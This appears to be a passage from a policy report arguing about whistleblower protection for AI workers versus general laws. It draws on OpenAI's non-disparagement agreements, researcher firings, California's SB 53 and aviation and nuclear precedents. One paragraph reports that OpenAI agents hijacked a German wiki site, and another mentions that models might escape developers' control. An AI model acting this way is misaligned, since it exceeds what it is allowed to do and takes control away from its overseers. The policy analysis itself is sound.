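Daniel Kokotajlo, one of the letter's signatories, left OpenAI in 2024. The company's exit agreement barred departing employees from ever criticizing OpenAI or even acknowledging that the agreement existed. Anyone who refused to sign could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned, according to the Vox report that Willison quotes. Kokotajlo refused, putting at risk equity that Gantt values at about $1.7 million and Sayidali and colleagues value at nearly $2 million.

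OpenAI changed its policy within days of Vox's May 2024 report. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he had not known about the provision (statement reproduced in Pixel Envy's *OpenAI Documents Reveal Punitive Tactics Toward Former Employees*). OpenAI then told former employees in a memo that it would not cancel their vested units, whether or not they had signed, NBC Los Angeles reported. The company also promised to remove non-disparagement clauses from its standard departure papers and to release former employees from existing ones, unless the obligation was mutual (statement in Quartz). According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024), this freed a majority of past employees.

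The blog post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* says that the agreements had silenced hundreds of people and that few had publicly confirmed their release. Some of the others may have seen no reason to announce it. Even if OpenAI never took anyone's shares, the threat to do so could have kept people quiet, because they could not know that the company wouldn't carry it out. Press coverage, not the law, led the company to change its practice.

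Employees who own equity face financial pressure even without the clause. In April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees sought to file a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. One of them, Todor Markov, told Fortune (2025) that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won, because much of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity. An employee whose warning lowers the company's value faces the same loss, even if the company doesn't retaliate. A ban on retaliation can't prevent that loss, but a reward might offset it, such as those the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) pays to people who report securities violations.

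The sums may be unusually large in AI, but biotechnology and software start-ups also pay staff in shares, and employers of all kinds use confidentiality agreements. Sayidali and colleagues point out that SEC rules adopted after Dodd-Frank targeted the tactics that financial companies used to buy silence. Those rules are a precedent for dealing with the problem one industry at a time. However, bans of this kind don't depend on anything specific to one industry, so a legislature could make clauses that buy silence unenforceable against protected disclosures in every industry.

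### A dismissal with two explanations

A worker who speaks up also risks losing their job. Ryan Beiermeister, OpenAI's vice president of product policy, opposed the company's plan for an "adult mode" that would allow sexual content in ChatGPT. OpenAI fired her in early January 2026, after a leave of absence. The company says she sexually discriminated against a male employee, which she denies (Landymore, *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*). It also says the firing had nothing to do with any issue she had raised. TechSpot gives a similar account, and both articles draw on reporting by the Wall Street Journal.

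Sayidali and colleagues present the executive's firing as part of a pattern and add that she had raised concerns about child safety. They also admit that the main difficulty is proof, since almost nobody can show that the firing was retaliation. An outsider would see an objection followed by a dismissal whether the company was retaliating or had good reason to fire an outspoken executive.

California's burden of proof would help Beiermeister in such a dispute only if her objections were protected disclosures, which is uncertain. SB 53's danger provision would not cover them, because sexual content is not on its list of catastrophic risks. She would instead need reasonable cause to believe that the product would break a law, perhaps one that protects children. A general danger standard might cover her complaint, so a dispute like this one is a weak argument for a statute limited to AI catastrophes.

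### What companies promise, and what workers know

If AI companies protected their own staff well, the law would matter less. OpenAI published a policy on raising concerns in October 2024, after the dispute over its exit agreements. According to the AI Whistleblower Initiative (2025), the other leading developers, including Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and Mistral, had not published one by July 2025. That month xAI told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, that it had a policy but kept it private because it applied only to xAI employees.

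Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing Policy Transparency* (2025) records that Anthropic still had no public whistleblowing policy in November 2025 but planned to share more soon. Anthropic had publicly described three internal channels with confidentiality protections. In the companion document, Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Whistleblowing policies* (2025), four companies said their policies protect people who report in good faith or with reasonable cause, even if they are not certain.

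When a company publishes its whistleblowing policy, outsiders can check what it promises. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* found OpenAI's policy vague about specific protections and objected that reports go through the legal team, which would also have to defend the company. The AI Whistleblower Initiative rates companies only on how open they are about their policies, so a good rating doesn't mean a policy works. A company can also rewrite its policy, which it can't do with a statute.

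The number of AI workers who know about these policies is unknown. Gantt mentions an anonymous 2024 survey in which many employees of DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic said they were worried about their employers' approach to AI. But Gantt gives no sample size, and being worried doesn't mean that employees know where to report their concerns.

A survey by the AI Whistleblower Initiative and Coventry University covers more relevant questions, including what concerns workers could raise, what stops them and which channels they have. Any employee of Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft AI, xAI, Anthropic or Meta can take it. Because the survey is anonymous, the organizers try to screen out impostors with trivia that only insiders would know and checks for inconsistent answers.

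No results appear to be public as of early December 2026. Any results will come from volunteers, so employees with a grievance may be more willing to take part, and the most frightened may stay away. To show that AI workers are worse informed than, say, bank employees, researchers would also need to ask bank employees the same questions. For now, the claim that AI workers are unusually afraid to speak depends on a few prominent cases.

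### Contractors and outside evaluators

AI developers rely on outsiders for some of their most important safety checks. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI gave two nonprofit research groups, METR and Redwood Research, six days to examine its internal records. In September 2026, Altman said OpenAI would expand access for outside evaluators, following Anthropic.

Weeks later, OpenAI fired three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. It said an investigation had found they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information," according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026). The researchers say this was a pretext. Korbak, the technical contact for the METR and Redwood investigation, says the company told him it was firing him for how he communicated with METR but did not say what he had done wrong.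 Balesni says he heard that he had spoken too much to outside safety organizations, and denies sharing intellectual property. Wang says the company accused her of accessing an executive's email, which she could see because of earlier work.

According to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), OpenAI said that all three employees had broken its rules more than once, that the problem went beyond their contact with an outside evaluator, and that it does not fire people for raising concerns. The company has not published the evidence.

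Even if the researchers are right about the motive, they may have no whistleblower claim. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI knows of no law that covers disclosures to private safety groups, and thinks such disclosures "probably shouldn't be" protected (quoted in Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions*).

One of the two gaps is that many laws leave out people who are not employees. Airlines use outside repair shops and banks use outside auditors, so the problem is widespread. New York has dealt with it by including independent contractors in its general law, so closing this gap doesn't require an AI statute.

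The other gap concerns who may receive a report, and here the argument for an AI-specific provision is stronger. An aircraft engineer can take a technical concern to the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft and employs engineers. In AI, much of the relevant expertise is in private groups such as METR. The "Right to Warn" signatories asked for a channel to an independent expert organization for this reason. An AI law could approve particular evaluators to receive reports and require them to protect confidential information. A general law could hardly name a suitable expert body for every industry. An AI-specific provision would be less necessary if a government agency hired enough specialists.

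The usual definition of retaliation also misses the pressure a company can put on evaluators by ending its relationship with them. The evaluator then loses access to models and records, even if nobody loses a job. Balesni worried that OpenAI would use the firings as an excuse to do this to METR. Financial auditors similarly depend on the clients they examine. Legislators could forbid companies to cut off an evaluator for reporting a danger, but a company would often have other plausible reasons for changing evaluators.

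### Only insiders see an unreleased model

LawAI (the Institute for Law & AI) argues that employees often witness wrongdoing well before the public or the government learns of it. The same is true of employees who see a chemical company's toxicity tests or a bank's accounts, but in some industries regulators also check for problems themselves. Aviation regulators certify a new aircraft design before it carries passengers, drug regulators review trial results before a drug is sold, and bank examiners can inspect the books. No single federal law specifically targets the developers of highly capable AI, so an AI whistleblower may have to do some of the work that an inspector does elsewhere.

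AI workers may also need to report dangers before a model is released. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) examines how the US government might run AI development itself. It notes that catastrophic risks could arise during training or while a company uses a model internally. Someone might steal the model, its developers might misuse it, or it might escape their control. Hastings-Woodhouse recommends stronger whistleblower protection because the technical staff would be the first to know.

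Outsiders sometimes discover problems that an AI company has not disclosed. OpenAI reportedly knew for months that its agents had hijacked a German wiki site, according to Nolan, but disclosed this only after independent researchers had revealed it. An insider could have raised the alarm much earlier. The researchers could discover the hijacking without an insider's help because it happened on a public website, but a dangerous capability found in a closed test leaves nothing for outsiders to find.

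Published research can also make such information public, but Kokotajlo told Fortune (2024) that there was a "chilling effect" on OpenAI staff who tried to publish work on the risks of advanced AI. OpenAI did not respond to the magazine's request for comment.

Some insiders get around the problem by resigning. Jacob Coxon left Anthropic in September 2026 and warned that AI could become too powerful for humans to control. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) describes the alarm in Washington after that week's warnings from Anthropic insiders. The speaker of the New York City Council then asked Coxon to testify (*Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing*, The Straits Times, 2026). Resigning attracts attention, but former employees can't report what the company's next model does.

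The secrecy of unreleased models is a good reason to protect insiders who report dangers, and perhaps a better reason to require inspections or disclosure. But it does not make a separate statute necessary, since a law for every industry could protect workers who report the same dangers.

### Harm that is large, fast and hard to reverse

Hastings-Woodhouse adds that AI capabilities can surprise even a model's developers and may improve in sudden jumps, so a risk could appear with little warning. If people lost control of a system more capable than they are, they might never regain it, so it would be a poor policy to wait for such a disaster to prove the risk is real.

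Suppose a researcher warns that a model could cause a $1 billion accident, and there is a 1% chance that the warning is correct. The expected harm from ignoring it is 1% of $1 billion, or $10 million. The $1 billion is SB 53's threshold for property damage, and the 1% is illustrative.

An investigation will not always prevent the accident, because the investigators may miss the problem or the company may not act. If an investigation costs $100,000 in specialists' time and prevents the accident half the time when the warning is right, it saves $5 million on average, fifty times its cost. About 99 of every 100 such warnings would be false alarms, but investigating all 100 would cost $10 million and save $500 million on average.

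In general, an investigation is worthwhile when *p* × *e* × *H* is greater than *C*. Here *p* is the chance that the warning is correct, *e* is the chance that investigating it prevents the harm, *H* is the size of the harm and *C* is the cost of the investigation, including any delay. Changing the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Assumptions | Average saving per warning | Cost per warning | Worth investigating? |
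|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | $5 million | $100,000 | Yes |
| The accident would cost only $10 million | $50,000 | $100,000 | No |
| The warning has a 1 in 10,000 chance of being correct | $50,000 | $100,000 | No |
| Nobody has the power to act on the findings | $0 | $100,000 | No |
| The investigation delays a release, at a cost of $100 million | $5 million | $100.1 million | No |
| The same delay, but the accident would cost $100 billion | $500 million | $100.1 million | Yes |

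False alarms cost little unless the company has to stop a release while investigators work. In the original example, the benefit disappears if five of the 100 warnings cause a $100 million delay. But a company's lost revenue can overstate the cost to society, because customers may buy from a competitor or wait.

The government's power to act on a warning matters as much as protection for the person who gives it. The Institute for Law & AI fears that the attorney general can't intervene when a dangerous release is legal. If so, protecting the person who reports the release may prevent little harm. Some employees would also speak up without a whistleblower law, so only the additional warnings it produces should count as its benefit.

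Under the formula, even a tiny probability seems to justify an investigation if the imagined harm is large enough, such as human extinction. The reasonable belief requirement guards against this because it applies no matter how bad the predicted outcome is.

The formula is not specific to AI and gives the same answer for a 1% chance of a $1 billion explosion at a chemical plant. Biotechnology is the closest comparison, because an engineered virus could spread quickly and be impossible to recall. A plane crash usually has a more limited toll, and governments can repair at least some of the damage from a financial crisis. The severity argument therefore favors strong protection in every industry where a very large accident is possible, which includes AI and several others.

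### Secrets and mistaken alarms

Companies have good reason to worry about leaks. At least some of the information at issue in OpenAI's investigation of the three researchers concerned the architecture of its infrastructure, according to a Bloomberg report that Nolan cites. A competitor would value this. The "Right to Warn" signatories agreed that trade secrets need protection, but their fourth principle would sometimes let employees publish confidential information, which any company would find hard to accept.

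Limiting protection to reports made inside the company or to the government, as SB 53 does, meets most of this concern. But the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 gives immunity to people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official only if they do so to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. A researcher who reports a danger that breaks no law can't safely rely on it. Congress could extend the immunity to reports of serious dangers, and could do so for every industry at once.

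Even a confidential report to the government could harm national security. It might describe how a model helps to make a weapon, or where a developer's defenses are weak, and a state office may be easier for foreign spies to break into than the company. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a finding by the RAND Corporation, a research organization, that companies may be unable, without official help, to stop determined governments from stealing their models. But the risk of theft also makes whistleblowers more useful, since employees are likely to know when security is poor.

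An employee can often describe a danger without attaching the model's dangerous answers. When those details are essential, a secure federal office whose staff have security clearances would be a safer recipient than a general hotline. Nuclear and defense contractors have similar needs, but most employers do not, so a provision written for AI could be useful here too.

Mistaken alarms can damage the reputations of colleagues who did nothing wrong, even when the alarms take little effort to investigate. Confidential early reviews reduce this harm. Investigators who hear too many mistaken alarms may also stop taking them seriously. Requiring workers to identify a specific danger and have reasonable grounds for concern reduces that risk. Protecting only the workers who turn out to be right would go too far. In the example above, 99 of the 100 researchers would lose their protection, and the one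 with the correct warning could not know beforehand that it was safe to speak.

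## Why might one standard for every industry be better?

The case for a common standard is an old one, and it starts from the fact that most of the reasons for protecting AI workers also apply to some workers in other industries. In 1987, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS), a federal agency that studies how other agencies work, counted more than a dozen federal laws protecting private-sector workers who reported health and safety problems. Its Recommendation 87-2, *Federal Protection of Private Sector Health and Safety Whistleblowers*, found that a worker's rights could differ "depending solely upon the industry." There seemed to be no good reason for the differences; Congress had passed the laws one at a time over many years.

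In September 2025, the California business groups CalChamber, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association made a similar complaint about SB 53. They objected to a "special, one-off standard for a single sector" in a joint letter quoted in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). ACUS wanted Congress to write a better law for workers in many industries, but the business groups wanted California to keep its existing law. So a common standard could mean more protection for workers in other industries or less for AI workers.

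### Two scientists and one virus

Imagine two scientists in California whose employers are each about to release a product that would help an amateur make a common virus far more deadly. One works on safety at a frontier AI developer, which plans to release a chatbot. The other is a biologist at a biotechnology laboratory, which plans to release step-by-step instructions meant for vaccine research. Both reasonably believe that an attack using their employer's product could kill hundreds of people. They know that no law forbids the release, but they report the danger to the state attorney general and lose their jobs for it.

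The AI researcher probably has a claim under SB 53. California's general statute, section 1102.5, protects only reports of violations, so the biologist has no claim under it. Section 6310 of the state's Labor Code protects workers who complain about unsafe working conditions. It might help if the virus endangered the biologist's colleagues, but here the danger is to the public. The biologist would have to rely on an uncertain public-policy claim.

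If whistleblower law is meant to expose dangers, it is hard to justify protecting only scientists at companies that train AI models, because the public needs warnings from scientists in other industries just as much.

In the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 53* (2025), the bill's sponsors countered that workers in more established industries can usually cite a broken rule when they report a hazard, while AI workers often cannot. John Bliss, a law professor at the University of Denver, made the same comparison with the chemical industry when he testified for a similar bill in Colorado.

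This is often true of biology. Federal rules govern laboratories that keep certain dangerous pathogens, so a biologist who saw a laboratory break them would have a violation to report. But rules about keeping pathogens may not cover instructions that a laboratory sells. The sponsors' argument explains why AI workers need a danger standard more often than biologists do, but it gives no reason to deny one to a biologist who needs it.

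Changing the facts shows when the industry matters:

| Facts | AI safety researcher | Biologist |
|---|---|---|
| California: hundreds could die, but the release breaks no law | Probably protected by SB 53 | No claim under a whistleblower statute |
| California: hundreds could die, and the release breaks a law | Protected | Protected |
| California: at most 20 people could die, and the release breaks no law | No claim under a whistleblower statute | No claim under a whistleblower statute |
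| New York: hundreds could die, the release breaks no law, and each scientist told a supervisor first | Probably protected | Probably protected |

New York's general law treats the two scientists alike because it covers substantial and specific dangers in every industry. When Governor Kathy Hochul signed the state's AI safety law, the RAISE Act, in December 2025, New York relied on that general law to protect AI workers who report dangers, according to the San Francisco Public Press' *California's New AI Safety Law Created the Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*.

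### Who counts as an AI developer

A law for one industry has to define which companies belong to it. SB 53 applies only to developers of foundation models, which learn from broad data, produce general output and can do many different tasks. If the biotechnology laboratory trained a model that only designed viruses, the model might be too specialized to count as a foundation model. In that case, SB 53 would not protect the biologist, even though the biologist would work for a company that develops AI and could warn of a danger the law lists.

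Governor Newsom had raised this problem a year earlier when he vetoed SB 1047, warning that smaller, specialized models could be as dangerous as the large ones the bill targeted, or more so.

SB 53 also covers only companies with a model that used more than 10^26 computing operations. Consider a company whose largest model used 9 × 10^25, which is 10% less. A safety researcher there finds that the model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. SB 53 gives the researcher no protection for reporting the danger. The company also doesn't have to follow the act's transparency rules, so its employees have no breach of those rules to report. Yet the model used nine times the 10^25 operations that the European Union's AI Act sets as its threshold for identifying models that may pose systemic risk.

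A computing threshold also goes out of date. Suppose a developer needs 2 × 10^26 operations to build a model with some dangerous ability, and better training methods later cut this by three quarters. A newcomer could then build an equally dangerous model with 5 × 10^25 operations, half of SB 53's threshold. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection acknowledged that the computing needed to build a model that could cause a catastrophe may fall. The law's only remedy is the technology department's yearly recommendations, which the legislature can ignore.

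A worker's protection can even depend on the company's plans. A company becomes a frontier developer when it starts training a model for which it "intends to use" enough computing power. If it plans to use 1.2 × 10^26 operations but stops below the threshold, at 9 × 10^25, its employees may still be covered because of the plan. To prove the plan in court, a fired employee might need internal documents that only the company has.

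The revenue threshold has milder effects. A frontier developer with $490 million in annual revenue falls just below it, so it doesn't count as a large developer. Its covered employees can still report a catastrophic danger, but the company doesn't have to give them an anonymous internal channel. It also has no legal duty to publish or follow a safety framework, so an employee who sees it skip a promised test may have no violation to report.

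| Company | Can covered employees safely report a catastrophic danger that breaks no law? | Is it a violation of SB 53 to ignore the company's own safety framework? | Must the company provide an anonymous channel? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $600 million revenue | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| 2 × 10^26 operations, $490 million revenue | Yes | No | No |
| 9 × 10^25 operations, any revenue | No; the company has no covered employees | No | No |

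The revenue threshold is based on the previous calendar year, so a growing company can cross it on January 1. If the company skips a promised test in December, an engineer may have nothing to report under SB 53, but skipping the same test in January could be a violation.

Business groups disliked these lines too. In their letter, they argued that SB 53 should "focus on model risk, not developer size," and cited DeepSeek, a Chinese company, as evidence that small developers can build influential and potentially risky models. They quoted Newsom's expert group, which had warned that thresholds based on a company's size could miss such developers while covering large companies in other industries that are only experimenting with AI.

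Unclear boundaries also lead to lawsuits. Luskin argues that companies interpret the qualifications in whistleblower laws in ways that narrow the protection, and that SB 53 has so many qualifications that cases will be slow and expensive. The same problem arises outside AI. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 947* (2022) analyzed a bill that proposed extra protection for people working on state contracts, but only if the contract was worth at least $25 million and the state had awarded it without competitive bidding. A worker would have to know how the employer won the contract to know whether it was safe to report a problem.

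Under a general law, nobody would have to argue about how much computing the employer used, though people would still argue about who is an employee or whether a danger is specific enough. Thresholds are meant to spare small companies the work of publishing frameworks and running reporting channels. That is a much weaker reason to limit a ban on retaliation, since small companies in California must already obey such a ban under section 1102.5.

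### Many laws, many deadlines

A worker who reports a problem may have rights under several laws at once, and ACUS found that the laws varied widely. In 1987 a worker claiming retaliation under the Clean Air Act had 30 days to file a complaint, while a worker claiming it under the federal law for migrant farm laborers had 180. A worker who assumed the wrong deadline could lose a good case. The Labor Department investigated both kinds of complaint, but Clean Air Act cases then went to a judge inside the department and farm labor cases went to a federal district court. Some laws protected disclosures to the media, while others protected only reports to an employer, a union or the responsible agency. Only some protected workers who refused dangerous work.

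Suppose an employee of an AI company in California warns in one email that a model could help make a weapon, that the company is misleading investors about this risk, and that a robotics laboratory is unsafe for staff. SB 53 could cover the first warning, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act the second and section 6310 the third, each with its own conditions. If the employee sends the email to the state attorney general, Sarbanes-Oxley does not protect the warning about investors, because the attorney general is not one of its permitted recipients. Section 1102.5, a broader state law, probably does protect it, since misleading investors is illegal.

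Other narrow laws may follow. A California bill introduced in 2025, AB 1405, would give some whistleblower protection to people who work for AI auditors. If it passed, someone who moved from testing models at OpenAI to testing them at an outside firm might come under different rules for much the same work.

The burden on employers is harder to judge. The business groups predicted "confusion and inconsistency across industries." But SB 53 uses the same burden of proof as California's general law, so employers do not have to learn a new one. Its internal channel requires new work only from large frontier developers, and the bill's sponsors said that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Microsoft already had internal processes of some kind. One extra statute is probably a small burden for such companies. The groups' argument would be stronger if the legislature passed a separate law for every risky industry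 and a company working in several had to follow them all.

### Whether a narrow law is easier to weaken

David Evan Harris, a former Meta researcher who advises legislators on AI, told a US Senate hearing in September 2024 that lobbyists weaken technology bills in California. He said they would arrive at the last minute and ask legislators to replace each "shall" with "may" until the text meant nothing, the San Francisco Public Press reports.

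Late cuts to SB 53 narrowed which risks counted as well as who was protected. In July 2025 the bill still barred large developers from using contracts to stop outside safety evaluators from warning the attorney general (Bennett, 2025, *Assembly Privacy Committee Analysis of SB 53*). A risk could also qualify if the harm came from a "scheme, or course of conduct" rather than a single incident, so several smaller attacks might have counted together. Both provisions were gone by September. The committee's September analysis lists the removal of contractors among the changes made "to address opposition concerns," along with narrower definitions and a rise in the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million.

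A general law may be harder to narrow. If a bill covers every worker in the state, a legislator who removes contractors from it also removes those in construction, health care and trucking, and their representatives are likely to notice. AI companies would also have less reason to fight over each phrase, because most of the people affected would work for other employers.

On the other hand, a general bill gives every employer a reason to oppose it. An early version of SB 53 passed through its Senate committees without opposition, which is hard to imagine for a bill that imposes a new duty on every business in California. Still, New York and Illinois managed to widen their general laws. No one has tried the two kinds of bill side by side, and one narrowed AI law is weak evidence that general laws resist lobbying better.

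### What opponents in Colorado objected to

Colorado considered its own AI whistleblower bill, HB25-1212, in the spring of 2025. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Public Safety Protections Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the original version would have protected workers who reported a substantial risk to public safety or security, even if the developer had broken no law. Workers who suffered retaliation could have sued for reinstatement, lost pay and punitive damages.

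Representatives Manny Rutinel, a Democrat, and Matt Soper, a Republican, sponsored the bill in the House. They expected it to affect about ten companies, because it would apply only to developers that had spent at least $100 million in a year on training models and at least $20 million on a single model. Law Week Colorado's *Bipartisan Bill Aims to Protect Whistleblowers at Large Artificial Intelligence Companies* quotes Rutinel saying the bill would not affect businesses, such as banks, that don't train foundation models.

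Supporters of House Bill 25-1212 argued that the dangers AI workers might want to report were legal. Nie (2025), in *Written Testimony of Michelle Nie In Support of House Bill 25-1212*, added that so few companies work at the frontier of AI that a worker blacklisted by one might never find another job in the field. Nie called for "robust interim measures" because AI was moving faster than regulation. If AI-specific protection is only a stopgap, it need not conflict with a later law covering every industry.

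Opponents of Colorado's bill to protect AI workers mostly had concerns other than equal treatment of industries, according to The Sum & Substance's *Artificial intelligence workers may get special protections in Colorado*. TechNet and the Colorado Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature because a state task force was still working on AI rules. Business groups disliked the right to sue and the possibility of punitive damages. Michael McReynolds, speaking for Governor Jared Polis's administration, feared that AI companies would move their staff to other states. His concern supports having the same rules in every state, which either a federal AI law or a general federal law could provide.

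McReynolds came closer to arguing for consistency when he said that Colorado already had whistleblower protections and should not give AI workers special legal powers. But those protections covered dangers inside the workplace, The Sum & Substance reports, so they would not have helped someone who warned that a model threatened the public.

Some opponents had little obvious connection to the bill. The Colorado Bankers Association testified against it despite Rutinel's assurance about banks, and Colorado Capitol Watch lists Comcast and two cable industry groups as registered opponents. On March 4, a House committee limited the bill to large AI developers (Colorado House Judiciary Committee, *House Committee of Reference Report*, 2025). Comcast had registered its opposition before that change, and the cable groups registered theirs two days after it.

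The committee approved the amended bill by 7 votes to 3. Representative Yara Zokaie, who supported the bill, thought its definition of risk was too narrow and wanted it to include financial harm and violations of privacy. The full House postponed the debate several times and never voted on the bill. On May 5, it postponed the debate to a date after the session would end. The Colorado Legislative Council Staff's *HB 25-1212* (2025) records the bill as lost on May 8.

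Colorado's legislators do not seem to object in principle to whistleblower laws for particular groups of workers. In the same session they considered a bill that protected only police officers. The bill gives officers a right to sue employers who retaliate against them, according to the Colorado Senate Judiciary Committee's *Bill Summary for HB25-1031* (2025), and BillTrack50's *Colorado House Judiciary Committee* lists it as enacted.

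### Consistency as an argument against any change

SB 1047's defeat in California is even weaker evidence about whistleblower protection. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan helped add the bill's whistleblower protections because insiders felt silenced by harsh nondisclosure agreements, according to The Markup's *Why Silicon Valley Is Trying So Hard to Kill This AI Bill* (2024). The bill would also have required outside audits and the ability to shut down a dangerous model, and it would have allowed heavy fines. Its 165 industry-side opponents warned of regulatory overreach in general, and Newsom said he vetoed it mainly because it singled out the largest and most expensive models.

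The letter against SB 53 is better evidence, because the three business groups explained why they opposed its whistleblower chapter. They said existing law already covered AI safety and was "intentionally tied to actions that are illegal," so that everyone knew which reports it protected. They also called the danger standard subjective, since researchers can disagree about what counts as a risk.

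Uncertainty about the danger standard is a reasonable worry, but it would apply as much to a general law like New York's as to a law for AI alone. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act protects employees who report fraud and violations of securities rules, not those who report substantial and specific dangers to public health or safety, as the groups claimed. If the groups were right, companies across the economy would already be subject to the standard they called too vague for AI.

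Under the business groups' version of consistency, neither scientist in the virus example would have a claim under a whistleblower statute. They would be treated equally, but the public would be less likely to hear from either. If the reason for one standard is that equal dangers deserve equal protection, California should extend the danger standard to the biologist, which the groups did not propose.

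The argument for consistency can be right whatever the motives of the people making it. But a legislator who drops an AI bill in exchange for a promise of general reform takes a risk, because some of the people asking for the exchange would probably oppose the reform too.

### Four decades of proposals for one law

In Recommendation 87-2, the Administrative Conference of the United States (ACUS) asked Congress to pass a single law for private-sector workers who report health and safety problems, with one definition of protected conduct, one set of remedies and at least 180 days to file a complaint. The Labor Department would investigate nearly all cases. A worker could ask for a hearing before a judge in the department and then appeal to the courts. ACUS also pointed out that several industries had no whistleblower protection, including aviation, shipping, food, drugs and consumer products.

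Congress never passed the single law. Instead, it filled several of the gaps with separate laws, and the number of these laws grew after ACUS complained about it. ISHN's *New advisory committee to strengthen OSHA's whistleblower program* reports that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), part of the Labor Department, was by then enforcing its own whistleblower provision and 20 other statutes, including ones for airlines, food safety, consumer products and maritime work.

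The next major attempt was the Private Sector Whistleblower Protection Streamlining Act of 2007, H.R. 4047, which aimed to simplify how the federal government administers whistleblower protection for private-sector employees. The Government Accountability Project, a nonprofit that represents whistleblowers, printed the bill as an appendix to a report that called the existing federal statutes "a mirage of protection." The bill did not become law either. At a 2014 hearing, published as the Senate HELP Committee's *Workers' Memorial Day*, senators were still discussing whether private-sector protections were adequate.

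Transparency International, which campaigns against corruption, has made the same case to governments around the world. Its 2013 principles for whistleblower laws recommend a single stand-alone law over a piecemeal or sector-by-sector approach. They would protect contractors as well as employees and cover reports of specific dangers to public health and safety, so both scientists would qualify. The principles are only advice, and Congress has not followed them.

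This history is the best reason not to make AI workers wait for a general federal law. Congress has had nearly forty years to act on Recommendation 87-2, and an AI researcher who finds a dangerous capability this month needs protection now. The states have a better record, as New York and Illinois show, so a California legislator has more reason than a member of Congress to think general reform could pass.

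A single law could also be weak. The nearest thing to a general federal whistleblower law for private employees is section 11(c) of the Occupational Safety and Health Act, which covers workers in most industries who report workplace hazards. Tom Devine, the Government Accountability Project's legal director, told the Senate HELP Committee that it was the oldest and most frequently used of these laws but also "America's weakest." ACUS had already faulted it for giving workers no further right of review if the Labor Department declined to pursue a complaint.

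Recommendation 87-2 might not have helped either scientist. ACUS left it to Congress to define protected conduct, but in discussing the industries without protection, it suggested covering employees "who report statutory violations." A uniform law built on that standard would not protect workers who report dangers that break no law. It could also take protection away from some workers who have it. The San Francisco Public Press found that federal laws for the aviation, automotive and railroad industries protect reports of safety hazards whether or not the hazards are illegal.

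Congress could avoid that loss with a savings clause, which would leave the stronger industry laws in force. But then a railroad worker would still have rights that a biologist lacked, and employers would still have several laws to follow. To remove those differences without weakening anyone's protection, Congress would have to raise protections in every industry to the level of the strongest existing law, and employers in every industry would have a reason to oppose that.

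## How have industry-by-industry whistleblower laws worked in practice?

The United States has decades of experience with separate whistleblower laws for different industries and subjects. OSHA now administers 25 whistleblower statutes, according to the employment law firm Ogletree Deakins. Supporters of an AI law also draw on this history. Sayidali and colleagues, who take the financial laws as their model, admit that those laws had to change over time. The laws for nuclear power, aviation, public companies and finance all left out people or reports that Congress later tried to protect, and most of those changes took years.

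### Nuclear power

In 1978 Congress added a whistleblower provision, now section 211, to the Energy Reorganization Act. It covered employees of companies that held or sought a Nuclear Regulatory Commission license, and employees of their contractors. The Three Mile Island accident happened the following year, so the provision was not a response to a disaster. A Senate report described it as nearly identical to provisions in the federal clean air and clean water laws.

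The nuclear whistleblower law had two gaps. Workers had only 30 days to complain to the Labor Department, and it was unclear whether the law protected reports made only to their employer. In Brown & Root v. Donovan (1984), a federal appeals court refused to protect a quality-control inspector because he had complained only inside the company. Other appeals courts disagreed, so protection for nuclear workers who warned a supervisor depended on where their plant was.

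General Electric fired Vera English, a laboratory technician at its nuclear fuel plant in North Carolina, after she complained about radioactive contamination. A Labor Department judge ruled for her, but the Secretary of Labor dismissed her claim under the federal nuclear whistleblower law because she had filed it too late. English then sued under state law for emotional distress. General Electric argued that the federal law displaced state claims like hers, an effect lawyers call preemption. The Supreme Court disagreed in English v. General Electric (1990), so a worker whose claim failed under the nuclear law could still sue under general state law.

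Congress closed both gaps in 1992. It protected internal reports, extended the deadline to 180 days and adopted a burden of proof much like the one California now uses. In 2005 it tried to extend the law to employees of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission and the Department of Energy. But OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Summary Chart* (2024) notes that sovereign immunity, which stops people from suing the federal government without its consent, bars claims against both agencies.

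### Aviation

Airline workers had no comparable law until 2000, thirteen years after ACUS pointed out the gap. Congress passed the Wendell H. Ford Aviation Investment and Reform Act for the 21st Century (AIR21) that year. OSHA's *Whistleblower Statutes Desk Aid* (2016) lists the covered employers as air carriers and their contractors and subcontractors. An engineer at an aircraft manufacturer had a claim only if the manufacturer counted as an airline's contractor.

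Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. The plane's flight-control software played a central part in both crashes, and the people best placed to notice a design flaw worked for the manufacturer, not for an airline. In December 2020 Congress extended AIR21 to companies that hold federal certificates to design or build aircraft, and to their contractors, subcontractors and suppliers.

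Congress extended the aviation statute twenty years after passing it. The delay supports the objection that narrow laws miss people who turn out to matter, as SB 53 may do by leaving out contractors who test models. But separate laws also have an advantage, because Congress could fix the aviation statute without reopening the rules for every other employer.

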